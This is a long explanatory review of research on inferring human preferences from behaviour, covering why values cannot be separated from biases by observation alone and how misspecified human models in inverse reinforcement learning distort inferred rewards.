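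Ng and colleagues prove a different result for biases that developers can't name, but they did not test it on real raters. Their method relies on differences between raters. Suppose one rater rewards accuracy and length, while another rewards accuracy and flattery. The method keeps accuracy, which both reward, and discards the rest. The proof assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden features and that the weights vary enough between raters. It also assumes that every rater cares about every feature that really matters, and that no spurious feature influences all raters.

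These last two conditions are hard to meet. The method discards a single rater's disregard for accuracy as a bias, but if every rater trusts a confident tone, it treats confidence as something they value. Recruiting more raters with the same weakness would not change the result.

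## Whether values can be separated from biases

If raters keep choosing answers with a confident tone, their ratings alone don't show whether they value confidence or trust it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to infer people's values and biases together, and that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

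### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function that represents what the person wants and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

Suppose a canteen sells fruit and cake. A diner takes the cake when it is next to the till and the fruit otherwise. Most of us would say the diner wants fruit but gives in to temptation when cake is within reach. The table shows this explanation and four others, all of which predict the same choices.

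| Planner | Reward | What an AI system would serve to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the dish with the highest reward, but grabs cake if it is next to the till | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Fruit |
| Takes the dish with the highest reward | 1 for the dish the diner takes in each layout, 0 for the other | Whatever the diner takes |
| Takes the dish with the lowest reward | −1 for the dish the diner takes in each layout, 0 for the other | Whatever the diner leaves |
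| Follows the diner's habits, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the dish with the lowest reward, but grabs cake if it is next to the till | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build such rival explanations for any policy. One treats the person as fully rational, with a reward of 1 for every action they take and 0 for every other action. Another negates this reward and makes the planner minimise instead of maximise, which leaves the behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel out. A third uses a planner that returns the observed policy for every reward function, so the reward can be zero. The observer can also reverse both the reward and the planner in the explanation that seemed natural, so that the diner hates fruit but is very bad at avoiding it.

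Noise in the diner's choices would not remove the ambiguity, since under Boltzmann rationality some reward fits any noisy policy perfectly.

### Why more data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation. Further observation then can't rule out any explanation in the table, since they all predict the same behavior. The ambiguity from potential shaping is milder, because an observer can often resolve it by watching the demonstrator in a second environment.

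The possible losses are large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an AI system must serve one of the two dishes. Whichever it picks, that dish could be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if the reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the largest possible loss.

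### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also provide a way to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
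2. A short program can turn the policy into one of the strange pairs. For the fully rational diner, the program only has to assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the highest reward.
3. The strange pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the policy, which puts them among the simplest pairs that fit.
4. The explanation that people find natural has to describe the person's biases in detail, so it is probably longer.

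The first three steps are proofs, provided the programming language can express operations such as "pick the highest" briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A full account of this bias would have to specify how strong it is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

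The natural explanation is complex, but so is human behaviour. If people's choices come from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might simulate both. The fully rational pair would then be slightly longer than the natural one. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, called the conjecture a strong assumption that the submitted version had not justified, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

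Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does not reliably distinguish the diner who wants fruit from the one who hates it. Reversing both the planner and the reward changes the program's length by at most a small constant. That constant can still matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language, and a language whose basic operation is minimisation could favour the diner who hates fruit.

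*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, gives a parallel from physics: a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Using this theory instead of general relativity does no harm, because both make the same predictions. Rival accounts of someone's preferences also make the same predictions, but an AI system would act very differently depending on which account it adopted. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. One account treats drinking coffee as the mistake, because the person would rather not depend on it, while another treats avoiding heroin as the mistake, because the person would want more after trying it.

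### What the argument assumes

The argument counts every function from rewards to policies as a planner, including one that returns the same policy for every reward and one that always seeks the worst outcome. Even if we exclude these two, because the first isn't planning and nobody consistently does the second, there are still blends, such as a planner that ignores the reward in half of all situations and is fully rational in the rest. The fully rational diner, whom revealed preference theory takes as its starting point, also remains. To exclude the remaining rivals, the observer needs a more specific idea of how people plan, and can't get it from behaviour.

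The argument also measures the simplicity of the planner and the reward together. Measuring only the reward would favour a reward of zero everywhere, and measuring only the planner would favour full rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well, and found that the strange pairs still do well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the extreme cases but not the blends.

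Finally, the argument assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where other evidence would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confidence. Suppose we could read her decision procedure and found that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when this was above one half. We would then conclude that she wanted the money.

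To learn this from Alice's brain, we would have to know which activity represents her chance of winning. We could also watch her play when she knew what Bob was holding. This would be informative only if she still wanted the same thing, which is another assumption about her reward.

### Prediction and improvement

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) makes a related argument. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of everything that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open.

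In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI system imitate that person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of their errors to show which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. They probably don't work for designing a city or running a company. We also can't find people's values by asking what the human brain is optimising, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. Christiano also suspects that cognitive science might eventually show that the question was not well defined.

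### Normative assumptions and people's own reports

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

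One natural assumption is that people usually know what they want and can report it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. The person's stated regret seems to show that the smoking is the mistake.

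However, a report is also behaviour, so a planner that ignores the reward can produce both the smoking and the statements of regret. A report therefore helps only if the observer assumes that it tends to be true. This is plausible for the smoker, but reports can also be biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change the values people express. In one study of the Allais paradox, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after the researchers argued with them, so an observer would have to decide which of their answers to believe.

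### Modelling particular biases

Another approach is to specify in advance which biases people might have. Evans and colleagues consider false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d days counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 once it is available immediately.

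Evans and colleagues simulate someone who sets off for lunch at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead, although another branch was closer to the starting point. Hyperbolic discounting explains this route well, whereas a simple preference for the café or for doughnuts does not. The café seems better from a distance, but the doughnuts are more tempting up close. Someone who foresaw the temptation would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

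The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise jointly. In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. An algorithm that allowed only random error inferred that the person preferred the doughnut shop, and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought that the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is hardly evidence that people make the same inference as the algorithm. Another experiment gave clearer results. 120 people were told that the person knew the area and saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who did not have this information,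 more often mentioned a false belief or a preference for one particular shop.

These experiments compare the algorithm's inferences with human judgments rather than with known preferences. Agreement therefore shows that the algorithm shares some of people's normative assumptions, but does not show that those assumptions are correct. The approach also requires someone to list the possible biases in advance.

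### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, so behaviour in one task reveals biases that also affect the others. This assumption is not enough, because someone who always minimises the negated reward is just as consistent as someone who maximises the reward. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Under the second assumption, the algorithm starts with an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

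They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or discounted hyperbolically. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Every algorithm used a neural network as its planner. The table shows how much of the achievable reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over demonstrators.

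| How the algorithm obtained its planner | Share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Started with an optimal planner and adjusted it | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimality | 67.0% |
| Learned it with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The algorithm that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 60–64% for the others. Its reward worked well with its own planner but was almost useless with any other. This illustrates Christiano's point, since choosing the algorithm with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one that was least accurate about what the demonstrators wanted.

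Learning the planner reduced performance because the neural network only approximated good planning. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the achievable reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though their full results are more mixed. The exact planner did better than the learned ones for almost all demonstrators without noise, even biased ones, but it recovered only 9% for a demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise.

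The version with known rewards was also given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 policies. Real observers rarely know what people want in so many cases. Shah and colleagues add that people may have different biases in different kinds of task, so a planner learned in one domain may not work in another.

Sometimes the form of the decision makes the problem easier. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions that trade off two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 20%. We need uncertain cases to learn this threshold, because if every patient were clearly ill or clearly healthy, almost any threshold would lead to the same decisions. The paper proves that, in its setting, uncertain cases can identify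 the exact trade-off even if the decision maker is not optimal. The proof must still restrict how the decision maker can go wrong, since otherwise the doctor's decisions would also fit a planner that ignores the reward.

### A biased user in one world and an unbiased user in another

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether an observer who sees only a user's choices can detect a bias in how the user perceives outcomes. They assume that the user wants good outcomes and learns from experience.

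Suppose the first of two restaurants serves a good meal 80% of the time and the second does so 40% of the time. The user tries both and increasingly chooses the one that seems better. The user's bias is static, which means that it does not depend on what they expect. They perceive a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v. A restaurant whose meals are good with probability μ then seems to serve good meals with probability

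ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

For an extreme user with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the first restaurant seems good 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40% of the time, and the second 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 60% of the time. The user will therefore tend to settle on the worse restaurant. An unbiased user would do the same in a city where the restaurants really served good meals 40% and 60% of the time.

Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices have exactly the same probabilities, however long the observer watches. Both users start with the same beliefs and perceive good meals at the same rates, so their beliefs and choices evolve in the same way. In simulations, several classifiers given only the choices did no better than chance at telling biased users from unbiased ones. The result holds only if the observer doesn't know how good the restaurants are. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell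 the users apart.

### Confirmation bias and forced failures

Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias differently. The user always recognises a success, but is more likely to mistake a failure for a success the more confident they already are. They prove that a user who starts out pessimistic enough about the alternatives may choose an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 choices. By contrast, the early mistakes of the learners that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied shrank as a share of the record.

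An observer who can intervene may be able to expose this bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. Suppose the user first expects that option to succeed 83% of the time and the two alternatives 33% and 38%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate for the favoured option falls to 23%, so they will probably switch, while a user who perceives every failure as a success raises the estimate to 95% and keeps choosing the option.

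In simulations with these starting beliefs, forcing the user to keep choosing the option identified the bias with 95% accuracy after about 16 failures, compared with the 260 required by the general guarantee. A gentler test let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it. This test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only 9.6 forced failures on average because they soon tried something else.

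The table shows which results hold for which bias.

| Evidence | Static bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | No observer can distinguish the biased user from an unbiased user in a suitable other world | Nobody has established whether an observer can detect it |
| Forced failures | No help if the user never mistakes a failure for a success; otherwise they break the equivalence, but no guarantee exists | An observer can detect the bias if it is strong enough and the user is already confident |

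Forced failures don't help when v = 0 because both users record every forced failure as a failure. They still have the same beliefs as each other, so they still make the same choices.

The guarantee for confirmation bias requires an extreme bias. With the starting beliefs above and a target accuracy of about 95%, it covers only users who at first notice no more than about one failure in 400. In simulations, both tests also worked for a weaker bias, where users at first missed about 92% of failures. When users at first missed about 89%, the gentler test did not reach its target within 600 rounds.

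Biechy and colleagues measured this bias in a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which played the user, but they did not test people. When the model expected success 83% of the time, it reported 35% of failures as successes. This bias is substantial but far weaker than the guarantee requires.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds when the observer can intervene, because their observer already knows how the person would respond to any intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, both of whom want successes and learn by the same rule. A user who stayed with a failing restaurant out of habit, or because they liked the walk there, could look like a user with confirmation bias.

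Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real users, who might become frustrated or leave. They say that observers should never fabricate outcomes, and recommend testing people only with their consent, when little is at stake, and with counter-evidence that participants can check.

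## How a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the inferred reward

An observer who can't learn people's biases from their behaviour alone has to assume a behavioural model, and any such model will be at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward, researchers could improve their inferences step by step. Two mathematical analyses seem to disagree about whether the errors in the reward stay small.

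### A short-sighted diner read as far-sighted

Suppose a diner can take a sandwich worth 1 now or queue for a hot meal worth 3 that arrives two steps later. The diner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, so the meal counts for 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the diner takes the sandwich 56% of the time.

The observer knows β and the value of the sandwich but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To explain the same choices, the value θ of the meal must satisfy 0.81θ = 0.75, which gives θ ≈ 0.93. The observer concludes that the diner likes the sandwich slightly better, so an AI system with both dishes ready would serve the sandwich, even though the diner prefers the meal.

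| Diner's actual discount factor | Value of the meal inferred with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.00 |
| 0.89 | 2.93 |
| 0.8 | 2.37 |
| 0.7 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |

Here a small error in the model of the diner causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The observer misranks the dishes only if the diner's discount factor is below about 0.52.

The observer could also discover the mistake by varying the length of the queue. With a discount factor of 0.5, the inferred value would be 1.67 if the meal took one step and 0.51 if it took three, so no single value would fit all the diner's choices.

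### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether this holds in general. They describe a reward by parameters such as θ. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the assumed ones.

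When actions are continuous, such as how hard to steer, a small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model but whose actions lead to an inferred reward with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

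In one example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end is better. If θ is close to 0, the person is a billion times more likely than the observer's model predicts to pick a point in a minute interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never chooses from it, which keeps the model error tiny. But when the observer sees a single choice, at 1, they infer that θ is close to 1, even though the choice is strong evidence that θ is close to 0.

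Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions the observer happened to see. More data would also correct the error in this example. If θ is close to 0, about 62% of the person's choices fall in the lower half of the line, which the observer would eventually notice.

Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × model error.

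The model error here is an average over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which means the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further.

With unlimited data, moving from the true parameters to the fitted ones improves the average log-probability of the observed actions by at most the model error. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d to the peak improves it by at least cd²/2. This gives the bound that d² is at most 2/c times the model error. If the model error is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the inferred parameter is within 0.2 of the true one. Halving the model error reduces this limit by only about 30%, because the bound is on the squared distance.

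The bound is weak when c is small. For a logistic choice between two options that differ in utility by θ, with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability, so it is smallest when choices are almost certain. If θ is at most 2, the factor 2/c is about 19. If θ can be as large as 10, it is about 44,000.

The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up leads to a choice between rewards of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could just as easily have a θ of 2 as 8, and a small error in the model could lead to inferring the wrong one.

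When the model assumes the wrong discount factor, its error is provably at most proportional to the difference between the assumed and true discount factors, but the constant can be huge. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. By comparison, a model that gives a probability of one half to something the person always does has an error of only 0.69.

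### Tests with simulated and real demonstrators

In experiments, the errors were much smaller than these limits. Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a grid towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearer but less valuable stopping point. Some of these people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, where the position of the landing pad was unknown, the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. In every case, small model errors led to small reward errors.

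Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the landing pad's location, using mixtures of the imitation policy and a near-optimal one as the behavioural model. Their inferences became more accurate as the mixture more closely resembled the players.

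This is encouraging, but the researchers built the improved model by imitating the same players whose goal they wanted to infer, and they already knew that goal. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, as in the sandwich and meal example. Real rewards usually have many, which leaves more room for error.

### Comparing rewards by how they rank policies

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined which modeling errors are harmless. They proved that the Boltzmann model recovers a reward with the correct optimal policies if the demonstrator takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. This result extends the argument for trusting majorities to sequences of decisions, and it doesn't require the noise to be logistic.

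Ranking all policies correctly is harder. Suppose the bus manager takes the better action 60% of the time, regardless of how much better it is. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model learns which action is better in each state, but wrongly concludes that a mistake loses as much reward with a good engine as with a worn one. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if it has no error other than a wrong β, which rescales the inferred reward without changing the ranking.

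By this strict standard, a wrong discount factor always causes a problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a nearly correct factor does not guarantee a similar ranking, contrary to what they had presumed.

Under one definition of robustness, a model is ε-robust to a particular kind of demonstrator if every reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour under the model is within ε of the true reward. At least one reward must explain the behaviour under the model, and the same limit must hold when the model is correct.

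The plain distance between two rewards doesn't show whether they favour the same policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it a long way but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward of 0.01 for soup and −0.01 for salad is very close to one with those values swapped, but the two favour opposite choices.

They use the STARC distance instead. To calculate it, they first remove differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as potential shaping, and rescale both rewards to the same length. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that pursuing one reward loses little of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies under that other reward.

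Under this measure, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. With β = 1, someone with the first of the two soup rewards chooses soup 50.5% of the time and someone with the second 49.5%, so an error of one percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Excluding small rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping.

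The error matters less if the person is nearly indifferent, since the wrong dish is then almost as good for them. STARC still scores it as a complete reversal because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst options, however small that gap is. The error matters more if the even split comes from carelessness. With β = 0.01, choosing soup 50.5% of the time would reflect a preference of 2 units.

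### Large rewards that nearly cancel

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so the inferred reward may be no better than an unrelated one. The theorem covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy demonstrators in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

To illustrate why, they describe someone who can go straight to a destination or detour through an intermediate stop. Suppose going straight is worth 0, and the detour gives a reward of −179 on the first step and 200 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour is worth −179 + 178 = −1, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes straight 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 could explain this behaviour with a reward of −1 on the first step and 0 on the second. But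 at a factor of 0.9, the true rewards make the detour worth −179 + 180 = 1, so an AI system that used the observer's reward and discount factor would wrongly avoid it.

Judging the result by the person's own discount factor does not remove the problem. A reward of 179 followed by a loss of 200 also explains the behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, but makes the detour look attractive at 0.89.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for wrong beliefs about what actions do. Suppose that on a slippery floor, someone who steers right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where steering right always moves the person straight right, the first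 reward favours steering right and the second discourages it. An observer who wrongly thought the floor was dry could see someone with the second reward steer right and infer that they want to move straight right, when their reward penalises it. Even a slight error about how slippery the floor is can have this effect if the rewards for different moves are large enough.

### What the two analyses disagree about

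The two sets of theorems are consistent. Hong and colleagues give conditions under which the inferred parameters are close to the true ones on average. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, which a single counterexample rules out.

The difference between their distance measures explains only part of the disagreement. It explains the result about small changes in policy, because the two soup rewards are almost identical by plain distance and opposite by STARC. It does not explain the result about discount factors, because Hong and colleagues' measure would also show a large error in the detour example, where the inferred and true rewards are about 268 apart by plain distance.

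Hong and colleagues rely on the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which lets them separate the effect of a wrong model from ordinary ambiguity. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under each standard model, all the ambiguity, including potential shaping, is harmless in the observed environment if the model is correct. A wrong discount factor makes the same ambiguity harmful, because rewards that are equivalent at one discount factor are not equivalent at another.

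Skalse and Abate also criticise strong log-concavity as opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give a counterexample, but their evidence that the condition usually holds comes from experiments with a single unknown.

Whether a nearly correct model is good enough therefore depends largely on which rewards the observer considers possible. If the observer can rule out large rewards that nearly cancel, as in the hot meal example, a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, but they point out that the restriction must not exclude the true reward, and behaviour alone can't confirm that it doesn't.

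*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that one reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment considered. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator does, apart from error due to limited data. This assumption covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal or noisier than the observer thinks, but not the short-sighted diner, whose choices imply a different value for the meal at each queue length.

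### Biases that make behaviour more informative

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave the observer the correct model of each bias and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward after watching the person act. In small random environments, every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, at some strength, made inference more accurate than optimal behaviour did.

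An optimal person, like the optimal bus manager, may do the same thing under many different rewards. In one grid, an optimal person always walks around a hole to reach a prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the nearer prize if it is worth anything, so their route reveals its value.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward they had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared most about speed. The observer started with a probability of 25% for each reward. Its typical probability for the true reward was still 25% after watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, but rose to 44% for five steps and 50% for three.

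They also proved that in some problems, optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

The advantage depends on having the right model of the demonstrator. When the observer instead treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person who walks to a small prize may not have considered a larger one further away, but the observer concludes that the larger prize can't be worth much more.

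An observer that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The observer also did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too heavily. This supports the view that approximate models are useful, although the random environments had only 64 possible rewards, far fewer than Skalse and Abate's theorems allow.

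Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. They did not test this on real people, and the robot would have to be able to model the people's bias.

### Options that the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

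The inference can go badly wrong if the chosen option is the worst of those the observer thinks were available. Suppose someone knows only two walking routes home, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and takes the shorter one. A robot wrongly assumes the options were 10, 20 and 40 minutes. It considers two possibilities, that each ten minutes of walking adds one unit of utility or subtracts one. With β = 1, the robot concludes that the person is about 24 times as likely to enjoy long walks as to dislike them. If the person takes the same route the next day, the odds rise to 577 to 1.

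If the robot had also included the 45-minute route, the odds after the first day would have been about 10 to 1. Those odds are still wrong, but less extreme, because the person did reject one longer walk.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated grids to test different kinds of mistake about which options a person had. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. Losses were worst when the person lacked the best option and had others that the robot did not consider. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot considered all the person's options as well as a better one, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did.

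A robot's mistakes about which options a person could choose from can cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from either of two sets. If assuming the first set when the second is correct hurts the robot, assuming the second when the first is correct helps it by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss from these mistakes is zero if both situations are equally common.

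Another experiment tested a more realistic bias. People may assume that a route has to end at the place marked "goal", even if stopping somewhere else would avoid the lava and earn more reward. The simulated person therefore walked through lava to reach the goal. The robot treated this as a decision to reject the safer route, so it learned a very inaccurate reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. If a person does something the robot's model ruled out, the robot should treat this as a sign that the model is wrong and switch to a safe default behaviour. The robot gets no such warning when the person overlooks an option, as with the peanuts.

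### Sets of rewards instead of a single estimate

More recent methods are designed to depend less on an exact behavioural model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and learning directly which rewards go with which behaviour. Shah and colleagues used such tasks to learn the planner first. Learning the rewards directly removes the need to specify how people plan, but the method still relies on people having similar biases in new tasks.

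In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward compatible with a stated limit on each demonstrator's errors. Suppose the rewards for soup, salad and pasta add up to 1. One diner always takes soup, and the observer assumes that soup is at most 0.1 worse than the best dish. Salad can then be at most 0.1 better than soup. Another diner always takes salad, and the observer assumes that salad is at most 0.2 worse than the best dish, so soup can be at most 0.2 better than salad. The rewards that meet these limits form the feasible reward set. The method makes no assumption about why the diners choose as they do or how their errors are distributed.

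Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the set eventually contains only rewards that make the best policy optimal or nearly optimal. This can happen even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as together they cover enough of the task. They also prove that a maximum entropy method, and one that ranks the demonstrators, can keep a substantial error in cases where their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

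One experiment used a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. With one inference method, the truly best policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With the maximum entropy method, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. For any given shortcut, 19 of the 20 demonstrators did not take it because they did not know it, so a method that fitted the pooled data treated their ignorance as a preference.

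A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and used the others incorrectly. The reward learned with the new method was higher for fully correct answers than for nearly correct ones 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

The feasible set can still include useless rewards, such as one that values every action equally. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy they believe to be much worse. This requires some knowledge of what bad behaviour looks like.

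The method also requires a limit on each demonstrator's errors, which the observer usually doesn't know. If the limit is 0.1 but the diner who takes soup actually loses 0.3, the method excludes the true reward, and data from later demonstrators can't restore it. A looser limit avoids this but leaves more rewards in the set. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking the results, but they have no principled way to choose it.
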